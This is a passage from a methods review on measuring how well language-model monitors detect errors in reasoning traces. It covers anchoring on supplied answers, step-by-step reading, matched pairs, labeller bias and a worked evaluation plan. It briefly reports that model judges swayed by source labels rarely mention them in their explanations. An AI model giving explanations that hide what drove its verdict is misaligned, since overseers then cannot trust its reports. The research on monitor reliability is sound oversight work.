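Monitors varied widely around this average. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew correct and incorrect flags at almost the same rate, so a matching answer seems to have led them to drop objections whether or not they were sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most selective of the monitors with at least ten flags in each group. Monitors that did better without the answer also tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.64), but eight monitors are too few to establish this.

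Committing first did not clearly improve the final verdicts. The table compares these verdicts with those of monitors that had the certified answer from the start.

| | Answer from the start | Answer after a first verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Specificity | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Exact localization | 0.379 | 0.418 |

Monitors located the exact error more often than in any other condition, but they also raised more false alarms. The main benefit of this design is that evaluators can separately score the first verdict, which the monitor gives before seeing the correct answer. The revised verdict is harder to interpret because a monitor that has already flagged a step may stick with it.

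### Reading one step at a time

Monitors had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.614 when they read one step at a time with the later steps hidden, compared with 0.637 when they read whole traces without being shown the correct answer. The two conditions also differ in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of seeing the conclusion.

When a monitor reads a trace step by step, an objection to any step flags the whole trace. A monitor that wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps will therefore flag about 31% of clean 12-step traces (1 − 0.97¹²).

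A monitor with the whole trace can also notice an impossible value in step 8 and go back to find the mistake in step 3. The step-by-step prompt told monitors to judge only the current step and assume someone had already checked the earlier ones, so they could not go back to an error they had missed. They also could not see any later steps, which may contain evidence of a mistake even when the conclusion does not.

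The lower score in this condition came mainly from missed errors, which rose from 38.3% to 42.2% of flawed traces, because the averages for all eight monitors imply a specificity of about 0.65 in both conditions. Yeadon and colleagues instead emphasise that false alarms accumulate, especially for weak monitors. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of clean traces in this condition, but it flagged 92% of them when it read whole traces.

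Two more conditions would help separate these causes. In one, the monitor would judge each step in turn with the whole trace in view, so this condition would differ from the step-by-step one only in that no text was hidden. In the other, the monitor would give a single verdict on a trace with its final answer removed. This would not hide the conclusion completely, because the last line of working often makes the answer obvious.

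Step-by-step reading is still the most realistic of these conditions for a monitor that must intervene before a model finishes.

### Answer swaps and planted errors

An answer swap leaves the trace unchanged, so differences between kinds of mistake can't explain its result. But the swap deliberately gives the monitor a wrong answer key, so it doesn't show how well the monitor performs with a reliable one.

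Researchers can avoid most disputes about labels by planting the errors themselves. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people on solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of these, they made flawed copies with one planted error each. They rotated the copies across participants, so that for most of the nine problems each format appeared in both a sound and a flawed version.

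Participants who reported an error also had to name its type, and some options, such as a missing reasoning step, described errors the researchers had never planted. Someone who picks the right step but the wrong type may have acted on general suspicion. A test of language models could include the same check.

With ordinary chain-of-thought solutions, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. With a format built on reusable templates, the figures were 52.2% and 17.4%. The format of a solution can therefore greatly affect a reviewer's score.

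These solutions averaged fewer than four steps, while the flawed physics traces typically had ten or more. Lim and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the type and position of the errors they planted. Planted errors have known locations, but they may be unlike the mistakes that models make. Natural errors avoid that problem, but experts must label them, and experts disagree. Evaluators can include both kinds to check whether a monitor's performance on planted errors carries over to natural ones.

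### Matched pairs with the same answer

In a matched pair, two traces reach the same correct answer, one by sound reasoning and one by flawed reasoning. In the tram problem, for example, traces A and C both arrive at 84 m. A monitor that only compares answers must treat the two alike, so it cannot score above chance, even if it works out the answer itself. This makes matched pairs a stricter test than an answer-blind arm alone.

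Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of this kind from mathematics problems with correct solutions. They damaged the argument in one of four ways while keeping the answer:

- removing a premise from the problem
- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one

Nine models then graded solutions from 0 to 3 without being given the answer. A grade counted as accurate if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. The researchers also tested 195 people on a subset drawn from grade-school problems.

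| Share graded accurately | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models | At least 90.5% | 25.2% (o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) | At least 97.4% |
| People | 83.1% | 74.5% | 80.3% |

Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, while people solved 80.8%. The models were also better than people at grading solutions whose answer and reasoning were both right or both wrong. But most of them did worse than people when a right answer came with flawed reasoning, although the models were also given harder problems to grade.

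Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to models working out the answer and then looking for it in the solution. The models' written reasoning often followed this pattern. They also found that, in open-weight models, replacing the internal representation of a right answer with that of a wrong one reversed many verdicts. So the answer can affect a model's verdict even if nobody supplies it.

The damaged solutions also raise the question of what counts as a flaw. Shuffling the steps of a correct solution or deleting one can leave every remaining statement true. The physics study's rule allows omitted derivations, so it would pass many of these solutions. People were close to chance at noticing deleted steps, which suggests that they don't always regard a gap as a flaw either.

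One of the circular solutions is hard to classify. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The solution is full of invented principles, but it also states that 20 is the number which, when doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60. GPT-6 Astra read this as the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave the solution full marks. Sun and colleagues classify the solution as a forced rationalisation, but the statement about 20 does verify the answer, and some teachers would accept it.

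Pairs in which the argument depends on one plainly false step would avoid this dispute. They would also supply more of the errors that matter most, since the physics set contained only two.

### Do warnings work?

A simpler design gives the monitor the answer but warns against relying on it. The certified-answer prompt in the physics study did this, yet monitors got no better at detecting errors behind correct answers, and swapping the answer still shifted their verdicts sharply. Every certified-answer prompt included the warning, so the study can't show whether monitors would have relied on the answer even more without it.

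In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with and without a warning. Eight models gave each of 20 texts a score out of 5. In some prompts, the researchers described the text as a revision and included a score for an earlier attempt, chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores when they saw this information.

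For one of the texts, the researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1. They asked it to analyse the text criterion by criterion before scoring, and separately told it to disregard earlier scores.

| Prompt | Without an earlier score | With an earlier score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Analyse first | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

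When an earlier score was shown, the warning raised the average from 3.817 to 4.043. But it also raised the average when there was no earlier score to ignore, and it did not reduce the difference between the two conditions. The first result alone would have made the warning seem to help, so researchers have to test a warning both with and without the information it warns about.

The warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three categories of compliance. On messages that an older classifier had sorted correctly, adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. On messages that the classifier had sorted incorrectly, its label still lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning.

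Kapetanovic and colleagues do not recommend any of these prompts for general use and regard leaving out irrelevant information as the direct safeguard. Warnings can also lead a judge to discard useful information. When Brown and colleagues told a judge to ignore earlier reviews, it kept more of its correct verdicts but corrected fewer of its wrong ones.

An evaluation needs a control even when the monitor explains its verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes experiments that labelled responses as recent or old, or as written by an expert, a person or a language model. The labels shifted judges' verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their explanations, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed most of the bias.

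### What the labellers knew

All these controls score monitors against labels, and the people who wrote the labels often knew the answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) describe building PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labelled steps that other researchers have used to train models to check mathematics. They showed labellers the correct final answer because it can help them resolve their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions, which could bias them towards one route to the answer.

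The choice of solutions gave labellers another clue. In the main phase, the researchers selected convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer. A labeller who noticed this would expect an error before reading the first step.

The *ProcessBench* annotators had the worked solution as well as the answer. So did the *AutoPRM* (2024) annotators when they marked the first significant error. Some automated methods use the answer too. In *STEPS* (2026), a language model is told whether the final answer is right before it marks the root-cause errors, and Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych label steps by aligning them with a reference solution. Labeling this way is sensible for training data but riskier when the labels serve as the standard for a test.

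The correct answer can also affect which solutions stay in a dataset after annotation. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. The researchers then dropped any solution that reached a wrong answer if the annotators had found no error in it, as Zheng and colleagues had done.

Labellers who know the answer could distort a comparison. They may read correct-answer traces less critically and miss subtle errors, so a monitor that caught those errors would be marked as raising false alarms. They may also work backward from a wrong answer to the step they blame. A monitor with the answer would tend to choose the same step, which would raise its localization score even if it checked no better. This could account for part of the rise from 0.261 to 0.379 in the physics study, where the labellers knew the answers,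 but nobody has measured how much.

Labellers also disagree about where an error is. In the physics study, the physicists and the language models agreed in 79.3% of cases on whether a trace contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error and 43% of the time on the exact step.

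The lead author settled disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. Disputes had to be settled this way for 42 of the 237 traces, including 16 of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers. The labels are therefore least secure for the traces that the central question depends on.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in *ProcessBench*. The first three annotators all agreed on 80% to 96% of the solutions labeled correct, depending on the problem collection, but on only 48% to 67% of those labeled flawed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because annotators could not agree. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test probably lost many of its hardest cases.

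A formal proof checker's verdicts are not biased by knowledge of the correct answer, but they can be wrong for other reasons. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method that translates each step into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and labels a step as wrong if the checker rejects it. In one example, the checker rejected a mathematically sound step because the translation used a form of a theorem's name that the software library did not accept.

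### Precedents in forensic science and peer review

Linear sequential unmasking is a forensic procedure for examiners who need information that could bias them. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's material. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should form an opinion of the disputed document before looking at the suspect's writing. An expanded version also puts the most objective, most relevant and least biasing information first.

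An examiner who already knows the suspect's fingerprint may start to see its features in a blurred print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing* discusses the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, from a fingerprint linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had played a part. Partly in response, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear order, in which examiners analyze the print from the scene before they see the suspect's.

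Experiments confirm that context can change forensic judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found such influence in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one line of research, fingerprint examiners often abandoned their own earlier matches after learning that a previous match had been a mistake. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a suspect's face with the faces of three candidates. They more often picked the candidate described as having committed similar crimes, though the researchers had assigned that history at random.

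This evidence shows that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that sequential unmasking makes examiners more accurate. The closest test with language models is the commit-then-reveal condition in the physics study, where the final verdicts were no better overall. The procedure still preserves the examiner's first opinion, so others can see what changed after the examiner saw the reference material.

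Journals can apply the same principle through results-blind peer review, in which reviewers judge the methods before they see the findings. The trial with a fabricated manuscript gives a reason to try this approach but did not test it, because every reviewer saw a result.

Both procedures suggest a better way to label traces. Annotators would first mark each trace without the answer, then see the answer and revise their label if necessary, and the researchers would keep both labels. Labelling this way would take longer, since even the mathematicians who labelled *ProcessBench* hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem.

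### A worked plan

Suppose a company wants to know how well a monitor will check physics solutions when nobody has the answer. It needs enough correct-answer flawed traces for a useful estimate, and the physics study gives an idea of how many. The interval for the effect of the certified answer on these traces ran from −0.196 to +0.030, a half-width of 0.113. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of traces, so halving it takes four times as many:

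correct-answer flawed traces needed = 24 × 4 = 96

total traces needed = 96 × 237 / 24 = 948

If the estimate stayed at −0.083, the new interval would run from about −0.14 to −0.03 and would exclude zero.

This assumes that the new traces resemble the old ones, with three solutions to each problem, so the company needs 316 problems. Writing twelve solutions to each of the original 79 would be cheaper, but the interval would shrink less because solutions to the same problem often share mistakes. The original interval is also for an average over eight monitors. The interval for a single monitor would probably be wider, so the company would need more traces.

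Natural traces alone won't provide enough errors that the reasoning depends on. At the observed rate of two in 237 traces, collecting 96 such errors would take more than 11,000 traces. The company could instead write 100 matched pairs of traces in which the flawed version depends on a false step but still reaches the right answer.

At the rates in the physics study, the 948 natural traces would include about 520 clean ones and 332 with wrong answers. About 200 of the clean ones would have a plausible false answer available from another solution to the same problem. Each monitor would then run under these conditions.

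| Condition | Runs | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer | 948 | How well the monitor does unaided |
| Certified true answer | 948 | How much the answer adds for each type of trace |
| True answer after a first verdict | 948 | Which verdicts the answer changes |
| Second look without the answer | 948 | How many verdicts change anyway |
| False answer | 532 | How far the verdict depends on the supplied answer |
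| Matched pairs without an answer | 200 | Whether the monitor can tell sound from flawed reasoning when the answer is the same |

That comes to about 4,500 runs per monitor. Step-by-step reading would add around ten runs per trace, which is worthwhile if the monitor will have to interrupt a model. The labels will probably cost more than the runs. Yeadon and colleagues lacked the resources to have physicists label all 237 of their traces, and this plan needs labels for four times as many.

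Two experts would label each trace before and after seeing the answer, and a third would settle disagreements without knowing who had proposed which label. The company would score monitors against both sets of labels. If showing monitors the certified answer improved their error localization only when they were scored against the labels made after seeing the answer, hindsight in those labels would be the likely explanation.

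The company should choose its main comparisons before running any monitor, and its report should state:

- everything the monitor saw, including the exact wording that introduced the answer and any warning
- what the labellers knew and when, and the rule they used for a false step
- how often labellers agreed on the presence of an error and on its location, and how many labels needed a ruling, for each type of trace
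- the number of traces of each type, and the score of a program that only compares answers
- each monitor's detection rate for each type of flawed trace, its specificity and its exact localization, with and without the answer
- intervals that keep solutions to the same problem together
- how many reference answers the researchers checked and corrected, and whether the problems were public before the monitor's training
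- which errors were planted, and how many traces or unusable outputs the researchers excluded
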